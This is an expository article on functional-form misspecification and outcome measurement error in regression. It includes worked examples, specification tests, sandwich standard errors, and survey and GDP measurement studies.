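# Functional-Form Misspecification and Outcome Measurement Error in Econometrics

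## The true outcome, the measured outcome and the fitted model

Regression is a set of statistical methods for describing how the average value of one variable, the outcome, changes with other variables, the predictors. Econometrics, the branch of economics that works with statistical data, relies on it heavily. An economist might regress annual earnings on schooling and age, or a product's sales on its price. Every regression needs a form for the equation, such as a straight line, and recorded values of the outcome, and either can be wrong. Functional-form misspecification occurs when no equation of the chosen form reproduces the average outcomes in the data. Outcome measurement error occurs when the recorded outcome differs from the one the economist wants to explain, as when someone who earned $52,000 tells an interviewer "about fifty".

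Researchers usually correct a wrong functional form by using a more flexible equation. When the outcome is badly measured, a more flexible equation only fits the measured outcome more closely, which can move the predictions further from the true outcome. Economists faced the problem of choosing an equation on a large scale in the 1990s, when cheap computing let them run thousands or even millions of versions of the same regression. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) compares that period with the present, when a language model can turn the same newspaper articles into many rival versions of a variable at almost no cost. The choice that needs discipline is now often how to measure the outcome.

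### The conditional mean and least squares

Suppose a survey records the annual earnings y and the years of schooling x of many workers. Sort the workers by schooling and average the earnings within each group. These averages make up the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases with the same predictors:

m(x) = E[y|x]

E stands for an average over the whole population, and the bar means "among cases with this value of x". So m(12) is the average recorded earnings of workers with twelve years of schooling.

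The conditional mean m(x) is the best prediction from x if the analyst judges predictions by their mean squared error, the average squared difference between outcome and prediction. If the analyst predicts the same number c for everybody in one schooling group, the derivative of E[(y − c)²|x] with respect to c is −2(E[y|x] − c), which is zero when c equals the group's average. The same holds in every group, so no function of x does better than m(x). The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives this as a theorem, along with the size of the remaining error, which is the average variance of the outcome within groups. Some error remains because workers with the same schooling earn different amounts.

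Averaging group by group stops working with many predictors. If an analyst sorts people by schooling, age, region and occupation together, most groups contain only a few people or none. The analyst therefore chooses a family of equations, such as all straight lines α + βx, and looks for the one that fits best. Least squares, which Legendre and Gauss introduced in the 1800s, picks the α and β that minimize the sum of squared differences between outcomes and predictions in the sample.

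The conditional mean need not be a straight line, of course, and it is worth being exact about what least squares estimates when it is not. For any equation f(x), as another textbook, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024), shows,

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(m(x) − f(x))²] + E[(y − m(x))²]

The last term does not involve f, so choosing f to minimize the left side also minimizes the first term on the right. Least squares uses only individual outcomes, but as the data grow it approaches the best approximation, which is the member of the family with the smallest mean squared distance from m(x). In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) split each outcome into the best linear approximation, a "nonlinearity" (the conditional mean minus the line) and "noise" (the outcome minus the conditional mean). The split does not require the line to be correct. They credit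 the econometrician Halbert White with working out systematically, from 1980 on, how to do statistics with equations that are only approximations. If m(x) is curved, the best line depends on which values of x are common in the population, so two populations with the same m(x) can have different best lines.

Functional-form misspecification means that no member of the chosen family equals m(x). A richer family reduces it. In a regression of wages, *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* adds the square and cube of work experience to the predictors, along with their products with education. The fitted relationship can then be curved, and least squares still applies because the prediction is still a weighted sum of the predictors. The same book approximates exp(4x) with polynomials for x between 0 and 1. A straight line fits poorly, a quadratic fits much better, and a cubic fits so well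 that the two curves are hard to tell apart.

### Two outcomes under one name

Everything so far concerns y, the variable in the data. The analyst usually cares about something else. The US Census Bureau's annual earnings survey is a good example, and an important one, since official income and poverty statistics rest on it. Each March interviewers ask about earnings in the previous calendar year, and one person answers for the whole household, so that nearly half of all answers come from somebody other than the earner. The true outcome, y*, is the quantity the analyst wants to explain or predict: what the person in fact earned. The measured outcome, y, is the variable that stands in for it: the answer. Outcome error is the difference between them,

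u = y − y*

The true outcome is a quantity in the world that may not be recorded in any file. In *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak (2025) treat even tax and social security records as a second imperfect measurement. An employer's report omits pay under the table, and a clerk or computer can link a worker to someone else's record. Other outcomes are recorded accurately but still differ from what the analyst wants to measure. For example, recorded sales fall short of demand whenever a shop runs out of stock. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended concept.

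The true outcome has its own conditional mean, m*(x) = E[y*|x]. Averages add, so the two conditional means differ by exactly the average outcome error at the given predictors. This is the outcome bias:

b(x) = E[u|x] = m(x) − m*(x)

Outcome bias can be small even when individual errors are large. Purcell (2024), in *A Comparison of Annual Earnings Data in the Current Population Survey*, compared the survey's earnings figures with employers' wage reports for survey years between 2005 and 2021. The survey figure was the respondent's answer or, for about a fifth of workers, a number the Census Bureau had filled in. The median gap was −0.3%, but the middle half of the gaps ranged from about 16% below the employer's figure to 24% above it. However, b(x) is a mean, and a median near zero does not guarantee a mean near zero. In the five survey years for which Purcell ran regressions, the survey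 figures exceeded the employers' by about 6% on average, measured in logarithms. Large overstatements among low-paid workers pull the mean up. In the lowest-paid quarter, one in four workers had a survey figure more than two and a half times the employer's.

Bias in the measured outcome distorts a regression's slopes if the bias changes with x. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel Using Linked Survey*, compared the monthly earnings that German survey respondents gave with the amounts their employers had reported for social security. Thurow took the employers' figures as true because a false report can cost an employer €50,000. Respondents understated their pay by about 7% on average. Thurow then ran the same regression three times on about 70,000 observations, using log survey earnings, log recorded earnings and the difference between them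 as outcomes. Other things equal, women earned 0.3149 log points less than men in the survey and 0.3023 less in the records, so the error widened the estimated gap, and the coefficient for women in the regression of the error was −0.0126. For workers in very low-paid "marginal" jobs, the shortfall was 1.6585 in the survey and 1.8052 in the records, so the error narrowed the gap, and its coefficient was +0.1467. The subtraction is exact because least-squares coefficients are weighted sums of the outcomes. The regression of u on x is a linear approximation to b(x), and its slopes are added to the estimates.

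Economists call outcome error classical if it averages zero and is unrelated to the true outcome and the predictors. Then b(x) is zero everywhere and m(x) equals m*(x). Error that is related to the true outcome, the predictors or both is nonclassical. Breunig and Martin (2020) point out in *Nonclassical Measurement Error in the Outcome Variable* that, with such error, the function linking the true outcome to the predictors generally differs from any conditional mean an analyst could compute from the data. An exception occurs if, within each schooling group, high earners understate their earnings and low earners overstate theirs by amounts that cancel out. The error is then nonclassical, but b(x) is still zero.

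In the simplest case, errors in the predictors shrink the estimated slope toward zero. This effect is known as attenuation, and Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls it the "Iron law of econometrics". Classical error in the outcome does not shrink the slope of a linear regression and only makes the estimate less precise.

### Three parts of the gap

Write g(x) for the model that an analyst has fitted to a sample and f(x) for the best approximation in the same family. The distance from the fitted model to the true conditional mean then has three parts:

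g(x) − m*(x) = [g(x) − f(x)] + [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − m*(x)]

The terms on the right are sampling error, functional-form misspecification and outcome bias. They respond differently to the two things an analyst can most easily change.

| Part of the gap | With more data | With a richer family |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error, g − f | shrinks toward zero | usually grows |
| Misspecification, f − m | stays | shrinks |
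| Outcome bias, m − m* | stays | stays |

Sampling error exists because a sample holds only some of the population. It grows as the model family gets larger, because the same data must determine more coefficients. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* gives an extreme example using data on 9,212 toy cars for sale on Amazon.com. A long list of product features, with their powers and interactions, produces 11,546 predictors. There are then more predictors than cars, and ordinary least squares no longer gives reliable estimates. Analysts with little data may therefore sensibly accept some misspecification.

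The bottom row of the table follows from the definition of m(x) − m*(x), which contains neither g nor f. Changing the equation or the sample size therefore cannot affect this difference, provided the predictors and the way of recording the outcome stay the same. To reduce it, the analyst needs a better measurement or outside knowledge of the errors in the current one.

### A worked example

Removing one part of the gap does not always bring the model closer to the truth if other parts remain, as an invented example with three groups shows. Let x be the level of schooling, which takes the values 0, 1 and 2 with equal probability, and let the outcome be annual earnings in tens of thousands of dollars. True average earnings rise in a straight line from 1 to 3 to 5. Workers in the middle group overstate their earnings by 1 on average, and the other two groups are right on average. The measured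 means are therefore 1, 4 and 5.

The best straight line fitted to the measured means has a slope equal to the covariance of x and m(x) divided by the variance of x, which is (4/3)/(2/3) = 2. Since x averages 1 and m(x) averages 10/3, the intercept is 10/3 − 2 = 4/3.

| x | True mean m* | Outcome bias b | Measured mean m | Best line f | f − m | f − m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
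| 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10/3 | −2/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 16/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The line's mean squared error is (1/9 + 4/9 + 1/9)/3 = 2/9, or 0.222, against the measured means, and 1/9, or 0.111, against the true means. The line is therefore closer to the true means than to the measured means it was fitted to. It has the true slope but lies 1/3 too high throughout.

A model free to take any value at each x reproduces the measured means 1, 4 and 5, so its error against them is 0, a perfect fit by the usual standards. But removing the misspecification has increased the error against the true means to (0 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.333, three times that of the line.

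The reason lies in the square. Since f − m* is the sum of f − m and b, its mean square contains a cross term:

E[(f − m*)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[b²] + 2E[(f − m)b]

In the example, this becomes 1/9 = 2/9 + 3/9 − 4/9. In the middle group, the measured mean is 1 above the truth and the line is 2/3 below the measured mean, so the two errors partly cancel. The flexible model makes f − m zero everywhere, which removes both the misspecification term, 2/9, and the cancellation, −4/9, leaving only E[b²], 3/9. Greater flexibility therefore raises the total from 1/9 to 3/9, because the cross term is negative and larger in magnitude than the misspecification term.

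These figures assume unlimited data. Suppose instead that the analyst samples ten workers from each group, and that recorded earnings within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Sampling error then adds, on average, 2/30 to the squared error of the line, which has two coefficients, and 3/30 to that of the flexible model, which has three. The total squared error against the truth is 0.178 for the line and 0.433 for the flexible model. As the sample grows, these totals fall toward limits of 0.111 and 0.333.

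The cross term can also be positive. Suppose the measured means are still 1, 4, 5, but the true means are 1, 5, 5 because the middle group understates its earnings by 1. The best line is unchanged, since it depends only on the measured means. In the middle group, the line is below the measured mean, which is itself below the true mean, so the two errors add up. The line's mean squared error relative to the true means is 2/9 + 3/9 + 4/9 = 1. The flexible model's is again 0.333, which is now a large improvement over the line.

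| True means | Outcome bias | Measured means | Cross term | Line against truth | Flexible model against truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 5 | −0.444 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| 1, 5, 5 | 0, −1, 0 | 1, 4, 5 | +0.444 | 1.000 | 0.333 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 4, 7 | 0 | 1.667 | 1.667 |

If the true conditional mean m*(x) is a straight line, the best line through the measured means equals the true line plus the best line through the outcome bias b(x). The best line through b(x) never has a larger mean square than b(x) itself, so the straight-line model is at least as close to the truth as the measured means are. In the first row, the best line through the bias values 0, 1, 0 is flat at 1/3, so the fitted line misses the true line by 1/3 at every x. But an analyst can use this rule only by knowing the shape of m*(x) beforehand, because the measured means don't determine it.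 They are the same in the first two rows.

A model with the correct functional form can still give the wrong slope when the bias in the measured outcome has that form too. In the last row, overstatement rises linearly with schooling, so the measured means 1, 4 and 7 lie exactly on a line with a slope of 3, while the true slope is 2. Because a linear model already fits these means exactly, a more flexible model would not correct the slope, and a test of functional form would not detect the bias.

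## Functional-form misspecification

In the 1970s, economists who studied production wanted to know how easily firms swap one input for another, such as machinery for labor when wages rise. The answer depends on the slopes and curvature of a cost function whose true form nobody knows. Many economists fitted the translog, which is quadratic in the logarithms of input prices and output. They defended it as a second-order Taylor approximation, which matches an unknown function's value, slope and curvature at one chosen point. On this reading, the estimated coefficients gave the derivatives of the true cost function at that point, whatever its form elsewhere.

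White (1980), in *Using Least Squares to Approximate Unknown Regression Functions*, showed that least squares does not generally estimate a Taylor approximation to the true function. As Chalfant (1984) explains in *Selecting Functional Forms for Cost Functions*, regression recovers the Taylor coefficients only if the true function has the fitted form. A Taylor approximation is exact at one point but may be badly wrong elsewhere. Least squares keeps errors small across all the data, so it converges to the best approximation.

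The Taylor line and the least-squares line can differ a lot. Suppose m(x) = x³ and x is uniform between −1 and 1. The Taylor line at zero is flat because the derivative of x³ is zero there, but the least-squares slope converges to E[x·x³]/E[x²] = (1/5)/(1/3) = 0.6. Many economists kept interpreting translog coefficients as derivatives, perhaps because White's argument concerned straight lines. Aizcorbe's *A note on empirical tests of separability and the 'approximation' view* extends the argument to the translog, whose estimates are unbiased for the Taylor coefficients only if the translog is exactly right.

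### Why the best line depends on where the predictors lie

The best straight line minimizes E[(m(x) − α − βx)²], where the average runs over the distribution of x in the population. Setting the derivatives with respect to α and β to zero gives two conditions:

E[m(x) − α − βx] = 0

E[x(m(x) − α − βx)] = 0

Their solution is β = Cov(x, m(x))/Var(x) and α = E[m(x)] − βE[x]. Every term is an average over the distribution of x. If m(x) is a straight line, its own intercept and slope make the bracket zero at every x, so they satisfy both conditions under any distribution. If m(x) is curved, no line makes the bracket zero everywhere. Errors at some values of x must then offset errors at others, with common values counting for more than rare ones. In the published version (2019) of their paper on models as approximations, Buja and colleagues prove that the best line is the same for every distribution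 of the predictors only if the conditional mean is linear.

A simple example is a line fitted by least squares to m(x) = x², with x uniform on an interval [a, b]. If c = (a + b)/2 is the midpoint and z = x − c, then x² = c² + 2cz + z². The covariance of z is zero with c², 2c·Var(z) with 2cz, and E[z³] with z². E[z³] is zero because the distribution of z is symmetric around zero. The slope of the fitted line is therefore 2c·Var(z)/Var(z) = 2c, or a + b.

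| Range of x | Slope | Intercept | Mean squared error against x² | Prediction at x = 3 (truth: 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0 | 1/3 | 0.089 | 0.33 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | −1/6 | 0.006 | 2.83 |
| [0, 2] | 2 | −2/3 | 0.089 | 5.33 |
| [1, 2] | 3 | −13/6 | 0.006 | 6.83 |

All four lines approximate the same function, x². An analyst with data from [0, 1] would report that a unit increase in x raises the outcome by 1, and one with data from [1, 2] would report 3. Both calculations are correct, and neither analyst would easily notice a problem. On [1, 2], for example, the line accounts for more than 99% of the variance of x². The mean squared error is proportional to the fourth power of the interval's width, so halving the width divides the error by 16.

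Buja and colleagues suggest that such differences between samples are one reason results conflict when researchers pool many studies. A reader can spot the cause by comparing the predictor's range across studies when there is only one predictor, but with many predictors, the samples may differ only in how the predictors occur together, which is much harder to see.

### Standard errors when the line is wrong

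The distribution of the predictors also affects the standard error, which estimates how much a slope would vary from one sample to the next. Textbook theory usually treats the predictors as fixed, so all the variation comes from noise in the outcome. When the predictors vary between samples, a curved m(x) makes the slope vary even without noise. For example, if y = x² exactly, a sample of two cases at x = 0.1 and x = 0.3 gives a line with a slope of 0.4, while a sample at x = 0.7 and x = 0.9 gives a slope of 1.6. If y were an exact linear function of x, every sample would give the same line.

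For one predictor, with r for the residual (the outcome minus the fitted value) and x̄ for the sample mean, the usual formula and its main rival are

usual: SE² = (Σr²/n) / Σ(x − x̄)²

sandwich: SE² = Σr²(x − x̄)² / [Σ(x − x̄)²]²

The sandwich formula is named for its matrix version, which has the same matrix on both sides of the term containing the residuals. The formula multiplies each squared residual by that case's squared distance from the mean of x. The usual formula averages the squared residuals first, which gives the right standard error only if their size is unrelated to that distance. A line fitted to a curve tends to have its largest residuals at the ends of the range, where cases most influence the slope, so the usual standard error tends to be too small. For y = x² with x uniform on any interval, the correct standard error in large samples is √(11/7), or about 1.25, times the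 usual one.

Economists know the sandwich formula mainly as a correction for noise whose variance changes with x. Buja and colleagues point out that White's 1980 article on approximation also proved the formula valid, in large samples, when the equation has the wrong form. They compare sandwich and usual standard errors in a regression of the number of homeless people in 505 Los Angeles census tracts on six tract characteristics. For the percentage of industrial property, the usual standard error is 0.321 and the sandwich 0.592, so the ratio of the coefficient to its standard error drops from 2.8, which most researchers would call significant, to 1.5. For median income, the usual standard error is too large, at 0.187 against 0.108. As a check, they refitted the equation to 100,000 samples drawn with replacement from the rows of the data. The spread of the slopes was close to the sandwich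 standard error for every predictor.

The sandwich variance estimator is less precise than the usual formula when the model is correct. It also needs a fairly large sample, and a few extreme cases can distort it badly because it depends on fourth powers of the data. Using it does not change the slope. In the x² example, the sandwich standard error describes the uncertainty around a slope of 1 on [0, 1] and a slope of 3 on [1, 2].

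### Testing the form

The commonest formal check is RESET, the regression specification error test, which the economist James Ramsey proposed in 1969. Yu, in the lecture notes *Additional Topics on Linear Regression*, sets out the procedure:

1. Fit the linear equation by least squares and keep the fitted values ŷ.
2. Compute powers of the fitted values, usually ŷ² and ŷ³, and sometimes ŷ⁴.
3. Regress y on the original predictors and these powers together.
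4. Test whether the coefficients on the powers are all zero. If the linear form is right, the test statistic (a Wald statistic) follows a chi-square distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom for each power. With two powers, the analyst rejects the linear form at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 5.99.

If m(x) is linear, adding other functions of the predictors to the equation cannot improve the prediction. Using ŷ means the test needs fewer coefficients. Ten predictors have 55 squares and pairwise products, but ŷ² combines them all into one variable, with weights fixed by the first regression. RESET is therefore especially good at detecting a conditional mean that is a smooth curve applied to one weighted sum of the predictors.

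RESET can miss other shapes. Suppose m = x₁ + x₂², where the two predictors are independent and x₂ is distributed symmetrically around zero. The best linear equation gives x₂ a coefficient of zero, so ŷ varies almost entirely with x₁, and its powers contain almost no information about x₂². Adding x₂² directly would reveal the curvature. RESET can also reject an equation when it uses powers of the fitted values but not when it uses powers of the predictors. A researcher asked about such a result on a mailing list for users of the statistical program Stata. Wooldridge (2011), in *Interpretation RESET-Test*, replied that it was unsurprising, because the two versions test different functions of the same variables.

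Wooldridge also argued that RESET is purely a test of functional form, although many researchers have used it to look for omitted variables. Suppose the mean of y given x and z is 1 + x + 2z, but the analyst has no data on z, and the mean of z given x is 3 + 0.5x. Then E[y|x] = 7 + 2x, so the regression of y on x has a slope of 2, twice the effect of x at a given z. Yet E[y|x] is exactly linear, so RESET rejects no more often than its false-alarm rate. Conversely, adding a relevant variable can make the test reject. If the mean of y is linear in x and z², and z is independent of x, the regression on x alone has the correct functional form but the regression on x and z does not.

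White proposed another test, which uses the fitted line's dependence on the predictors' distribution. The analyst fits the equation twice, once by ordinary least squares and once with extra weight on some cases, which has much the same effect as changing that distribution. If m(x) is linear, both fits converge to the same line, so a large difference between them is evidence of curvature. White recommended putting the extra weight where the linear approximation is poor.

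All these tests look in particular directions. A comparison with a nonparametric regression, one that does not fix the shape of the curve in advance, can detect any systematic departure if there are enough data. Shalizi (2024), in *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, works through a case with 300 simulated observations, where m(x) = log(1 + x), x lies between 0 and 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15. The straight line looks good by the usual standards and accounts for 81% of the variance. The test runs as follows:

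1. Fit the line and record its mean squared error, here 0.0311.
2. Fit a kernel regression, which predicts each outcome from a weighted average of nearby cases, and record its error, here 0.0240. The difference is about 0.007.
3. Simulate new outcomes from the fitted line, as if it were true, and repeat both fits on the simulated data. Any advantage the kernel regression has here comes from fitting noise.
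4. Repeat the simulation many times and count how often the simulated difference exceeds the real one.

None of 200 simulated differences was as large as the real one, so the p-value was about 1/201, or 0.005. When Shalizi applied the same test to data from a truly linear relationship, the p-value was 0.14. A high p-value doesn't establish that the relationship is linear, since the sample may be too small. This problem grows with the number of predictors, because the kernel regression uses most of the data to estimate the general shape of the surface. For such cases, Shalizi suggests comparing the linear equation with a sum of separate curves, one for each predictor, as a compromise.

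Yu also describes tests by Bierens and by Zheng that can detect any departure from the linear form. Zheng's is the easier to explain. Let e be the outcome minus the best linear prediction and f(x) the density of the predictors. Then

E[e·E[e|x]·f(x)] = E[(E[e|x])²·f(x)]

The right side is zero only if the average error is zero at essentially every x, which means the linear form is correct. Otherwise it is positive. The test estimates the left side from the data.

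### More flexible equations

After rejecting a functional form, an analyst can add polynomial terms or use splines, which join short polynomial pieces smoothly at chosen points. Kernel regression and machine-learning methods such as random forests and neural networks let the data determine most of the shape. For cost functions, the econometrician Ronald Gallant proposed adding sine and cosine terms. El Badawi, Gallant and Souza (1983) used this form to answer White's criticism in *An Elasticity can be Estimated Consistently without a Priori Knowledge*. The estimated elasticities converge to the true ones if the true elasticities do not oscillate wildly and the number of coefficients grows with the number of observations.

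Flexible forms give estimates with more variance. If the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the fitted values of a least-squares equation with p coefficients have an average sampling variance of σ²p/n at the n observed points. A cubic polynomial in ten predictors, with all the interactions, has 286 coefficients, against 11 for the linear equation. Chalfant describes how this affected an old dispute over whether energy and capital in US manufacturing are complements, which firms use together, or substitutes. Complements have a negative elasticity of substitution. A flexible family that contains the translog as a limiting case had supported the view that energy and capital are complements. Gallant's form, fitted to the same data, gave an elasticity of −4.2 for 1959 with a standard error of 3.5, so a 95% interval runs from about −11 to +2.7. When Gallant and Golub restricted the curvature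 of the cost function to what economic theory requires at 1959 prices, the estimate became +1.2, so the earlier finding had depended partly on the choice of equation.

Kernel regression has a similar problem with many predictors. If four predictors are independent and uniform, a neighborhood that spans a tenth of the range of each contains one case in 10,000. For smooth curves, the squared error of the best nonparametric methods shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+k)), where k is the number of predictors. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one predictor and about 11 times as much with ten. With a correctly specified linear equation, it takes twice as much.

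A slightly wrong equation can therefore predict better than a flexible one until the sample is fairly large. Shalizi simulated outcomes from an almost straight conditional mean, 0.2 + 0.5x(1 + sin(x)/10) for x between 0 and 3, and compared a line with a kernel regression on new data. The line predicted slightly better until the sample reached nearly 500 cases. A line also came closer to the truth than a perfect fit in the three-group example above, but here the cause is sampling error, and more data remove the advantage.

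Flexibility also gives little protection outside the range of the data. On [0, 3], the best quadratic approximation to log(1 + x) has a mean squared error of 0.0002, against 0.0043 for the best line. But the quadratic peaks at about x = 3.8 and then falls, while the logarithm keeps rising. At x = 6 the true value is 1.95, the line predicts 2.80 and the quadratic predicts 0.94, so the quadratic is slightly further off. A random forest averages outcomes in its training data, so its predictions cannot exceed the largest of them. If those data come from x² on [0, 2], the forest never predicts more than 4, even at x = 3, where the true value is 9. We cannot tell from data inside the range which extension is right, because many functions agree there and differ beyond it.

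### Does a misspecified model estimate anything useful?

The statistician David Freedman objected that sandwich standard errors measure the variance of an estimator for "the wrong parameter", and that even an exact margin of error is of little use if nobody wanted the parameter. Buja and colleagues reply that flaws such as curvature often go undetected, and that an analyst may reasonably accept them for the sake of a simple summary. They note that the slope of the best line is a definite property of the population and can be interpreted without assuming linearity. It is the average slope of the lines through random pairs of cases, weighted by (x − x′)², where x and x′ are the predictor values in each pair, so distant pairs count most. For y = x², each pairwise slope is x + x′, and if x is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], the weighted average is 1. *A Note on Parameter Estimation for Misspecified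 Regression Models with Heteroskedastic Errors* (Long, 2015), motivated by problems in astronomy, also treats the slope of the best line as useful information about a curved relationship.

With one predictor, the pairwise formula supports at least a claim about direction when m(x) rises throughout. The slope between any two points on the curve is then positive, so the slope of the best line is positive too. If m(x) falls and then rises, the best line may not reveal the relationship. For example, the best line through x² on [−1, 1] is flat, although x completely determines the outcome.

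With several predictors, even the sign of a coefficient can be wrong. Suppose the outcome is exactly z², with z uniform on [−1, 1], and a second predictor x equals z² plus independent noise of the same variance as z². Once z is known, x makes no difference to the outcome. But a linear equation in x and z cannot represent z², and x is a noisy substitute for it, so the regression gives x a coefficient of 1/2. A sandwich standard error would be correct for this coefficient, which would look highly significant in a large sample. Freedman's objection seems right here if the analyst wants to know what x contributes at a given z, but 1/2 is the right coefficient if the analyst only wants the best linear forecast in the same population.

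The defense is therefore strongest for prediction in a population like the one the data came from, and much weaker when the analyst applies a slope to a different population. A line fitted to x² on [0, 1] implies that moving a case from 1 to 2 raises the outcome by 1, but the true increase is 3. The analyst can avoid some of this error by stating which population a slope refers to. With data on [0, 2], the analyst can recover the curve with a flexible fit and average its derivative over any part of that range. The average is 1 for cases on [0, 1] and 3 for cases on [1, 2], whereas a straight line gives 2 for both groups.

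## Outcome errors in linear regression

The slope of the best line depends on the outcome only through its covariance with the predictor. The effect of outcome error is therefore easy to derive, whether or not the conditional mean is straight. Since y = y* + u,

Cov(x, y)/Var(x) = Cov(x, y*)/Var(x) + Cov(x, u)/Var(x)

The second term on the right is the slope from regressing the outcome error on x, a slope Thurow calculated for German pay. Outcome error therefore biases the estimated slope only if the error is correlated with x. Since Cov(x, u) equals Cov(x, b(x)), the error affects the estimated slope only through its average at each x.

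With several predictors, the same sum holds for each coefficient. Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989), in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, show that the bias in a predictor's coefficient equals that predictor's coefficient in a regression of the error on all the predictors. The choice of predictors therefore affects which coefficients are biased. Suppose workers overstate log earnings by an extra 0.01 for each year of age, and workers with one more year of schooling are on average one year younger. In a regression on schooling alone, the error lowers the slope by 0.01. If the analyst adds age, the coefficient on schooling no longer has this bias, and the coefficient on age is 0.01 too high.

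### Classical error

Classical error averages zero at every x, so the second term vanishes and the slope is right. The error still adds scatter. If e is the distance of the true outcome from the line, and both e and u have the same variance at every x, then in a sample of n cases

SE² ≈ [Var(e) + Var(u)] / [n·Var(x)]

If Var(u) is a third of Var(e), the standard error rises by about 15%, and the analyst needs a third more cases to restore the original precision. A regression that explains 30% of the variance of the true outcome explains 24% of the variance of the measured one. Hypothesis tests remain valid but are less likely to detect real effects.

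Outcome error can be classical on one scale but not on another. Suppose that at every level of pay, half of workers overstate their earnings by $5,000 and half understate them by $5,000. The error in dollars averages zero at every level, but the average error in logarithms is ½[ln(1.25) + ln(0.75)] = −0.032 for workers who earn $20,000 and −0.002 for those who earn $80,000. A regression of log earnings therefore overstates the gap between the two groups by 0.03. An analyst who switches to logs to make a relationship linear may introduce a small bias from outcome error. Error in yes-or-no outcomes is always nonclassical, whatever the units.

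### Mean-reverting error

Suppose people with high earnings tend to understate them and people with low earnings tend to overstate them. A simple model is

u = −d(y* − μ) + noise

where μ is the population mean of the true outcome, d lies between 0 and 1, and the noise is unrelated to everything else. Averaging at a given x gives b(x) = −d(m*(x) − μ), and so

m(x) = μ + (1 − d)(m*(x) − μ)

The measured conditional mean is the true one flattened toward μ, so every slope shrinks by the factor 1 − d. If d is 0.2 and a year of schooling raises earnings by 10%, the regression gives 8%. The flattening preserves the signs of the slopes, the ratios between them, and the shape of the curve up to scale. It also leaves the ratio of a slope to its standard error unchanged, because it shrinks the scatter around the line by the same factor. Only the noise term makes the result look less significant.

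Bound, Brown and colleagues estimated d, the slope of the error on true log earnings, using payroll records from a large manufacturing company. Interviewers surveyed 418 of its workers in 1983, then 341 of them again four years later, along with 151 more hourly workers. The estimates for men implied that a regression could understate effects on earnings by 10% to 17%. Because the workers all had the same employer, their true earnings varied less than those of the general population, and the same reporting errors have a larger effect in such a sample.

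### Best guesses and missing signal

Mean reversion can arise even when everybody answers as well as they can. Hyslop and Imbens (2000), in *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, suggest that people who are unsure of a figure may give their best estimate of it. When they have only a vague impression of the figure, a good estimate will be closer to the typical value.

Suppose a woman reports her husband's earnings for him. Men's earnings average $50,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, and her impression of his earnings equals the truth plus an independent error with a standard deviation of $10,000. If both quantities are normally distributed, the guess with the smallest mean squared error gives her impression a weight of 20²/(20² + 10²) = 0.8 and the population average a weight of 0.2. If she reports this guess, he earned $70,000, and her impression is exactly right,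 she reports $66,000. Across many such couples, the reporting error is mean-reverting with d = 0.2.

In general, a respondent's best guess is y = E[y*|z], where z is everything the respondent knows. The part of the truth that the guess misses, ζ = y* − y, is unrelated to the guess, because otherwise the respondent could have improved it. The outcome error is −ζ, so it is unrelated to the report and negatively related to the truth. Classical error, by contrast, is unrelated to the truth and positively related to the report. In the published version of their paper, Hyslop and Imbens conclude that best-guess error does no harm in a predictor but biases slopes toward zero when it affects the outcome, which is the reverse of the usual advice about regressions.

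There is an important exception. If the woman also uses her husband's schooling, she pulls her guess toward the average for men with his schooling. Some guesses in each schooling group are then too high and others too low, but they average out to the true group mean, and the slope on schooling is unbiased. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, states the condition generally. If the predictor is part of z, the slope is right. If it is not, the slope with a single predictor becomes

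β × Var(E[x|z])/Var(x)

so it shrinks to the share of the predictor's variance that z can account for.

Nalewaik studies measurement error in national accounts. A statistical agency does not observe every transaction, and it has no usable quarterly data for many services, so it extrapolates from trends. The resulting estimate of growth misses some of the true variation, which Nalewaik calls lack-of-signal error. Revisions to US growth provide evidence of this error, because the later estimates use better data and vary more from quarter to quarter than the first ones. If classical noise were the main fault of the early estimates, removing it would have made the later estimates vary less.

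The accounts measure output both as gross domestic product (GDP), which adds up spending, and as gross domestic income (GDI), which adds up incomes. With perfect data the two would be equal. After 1984 the correlation between their quarterly growth rates fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Assuming that neither contains classical noise, Nalewaik calculates that measured GDP growth captures at most 70% of the variance of true growth.

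To see whether this biases regressions, Nalewaik regressed growth on current and past changes in a broad US stock index. Share prices may reflect information about the economy that the agency lacks. The coefficients summed to about two-thirds as much when the outcome was the first GDP estimate as when it was revised GDP (difference 0.072, standard error 0.036). The sum for revised GDP was about two-thirds of the sum for revised GDI (difference 0.116, standard error 0.040). If the errors had been classical, the sums would have differed only by chance.

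Investors' reactions to errors in reported corporate profits, which GDI counts directly, do not seem to explain the size of the coefficients. Such reactions should raise the coefficients most in the early GDI figures, before profits are corrected using tax records, yet the sum of the coefficients was less than half as large with the early figures as with the revised ones. Taking profits out of GDI raised the sum further.

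Missing signal also makes standard errors misleadingly small, because the agency's figure leaves out part of the scatter of true growth around the regression line. Nalewaik illustrates this with an absurd procedure in which an analyst regresses the true outcome on x and a few variables unrelated to x, then regresses the fitted values on x. The second regression gives the same slope on x as the first, but its standard error is smaller the fewer other variables there are, and is zero when there are none. An agency that fills gaps with predictions does something similar before the economist sees the data.

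### One-sided error

Some outcomes are mismeasured mostly in one direction. In December 2017, the official death toll of Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64, while a later survey-based estimate was 4,645. Millimet and Parmeter (2019), in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, discuss this case along with deaths in civil wars, convictions for corruption and factories' self-reported emissions.

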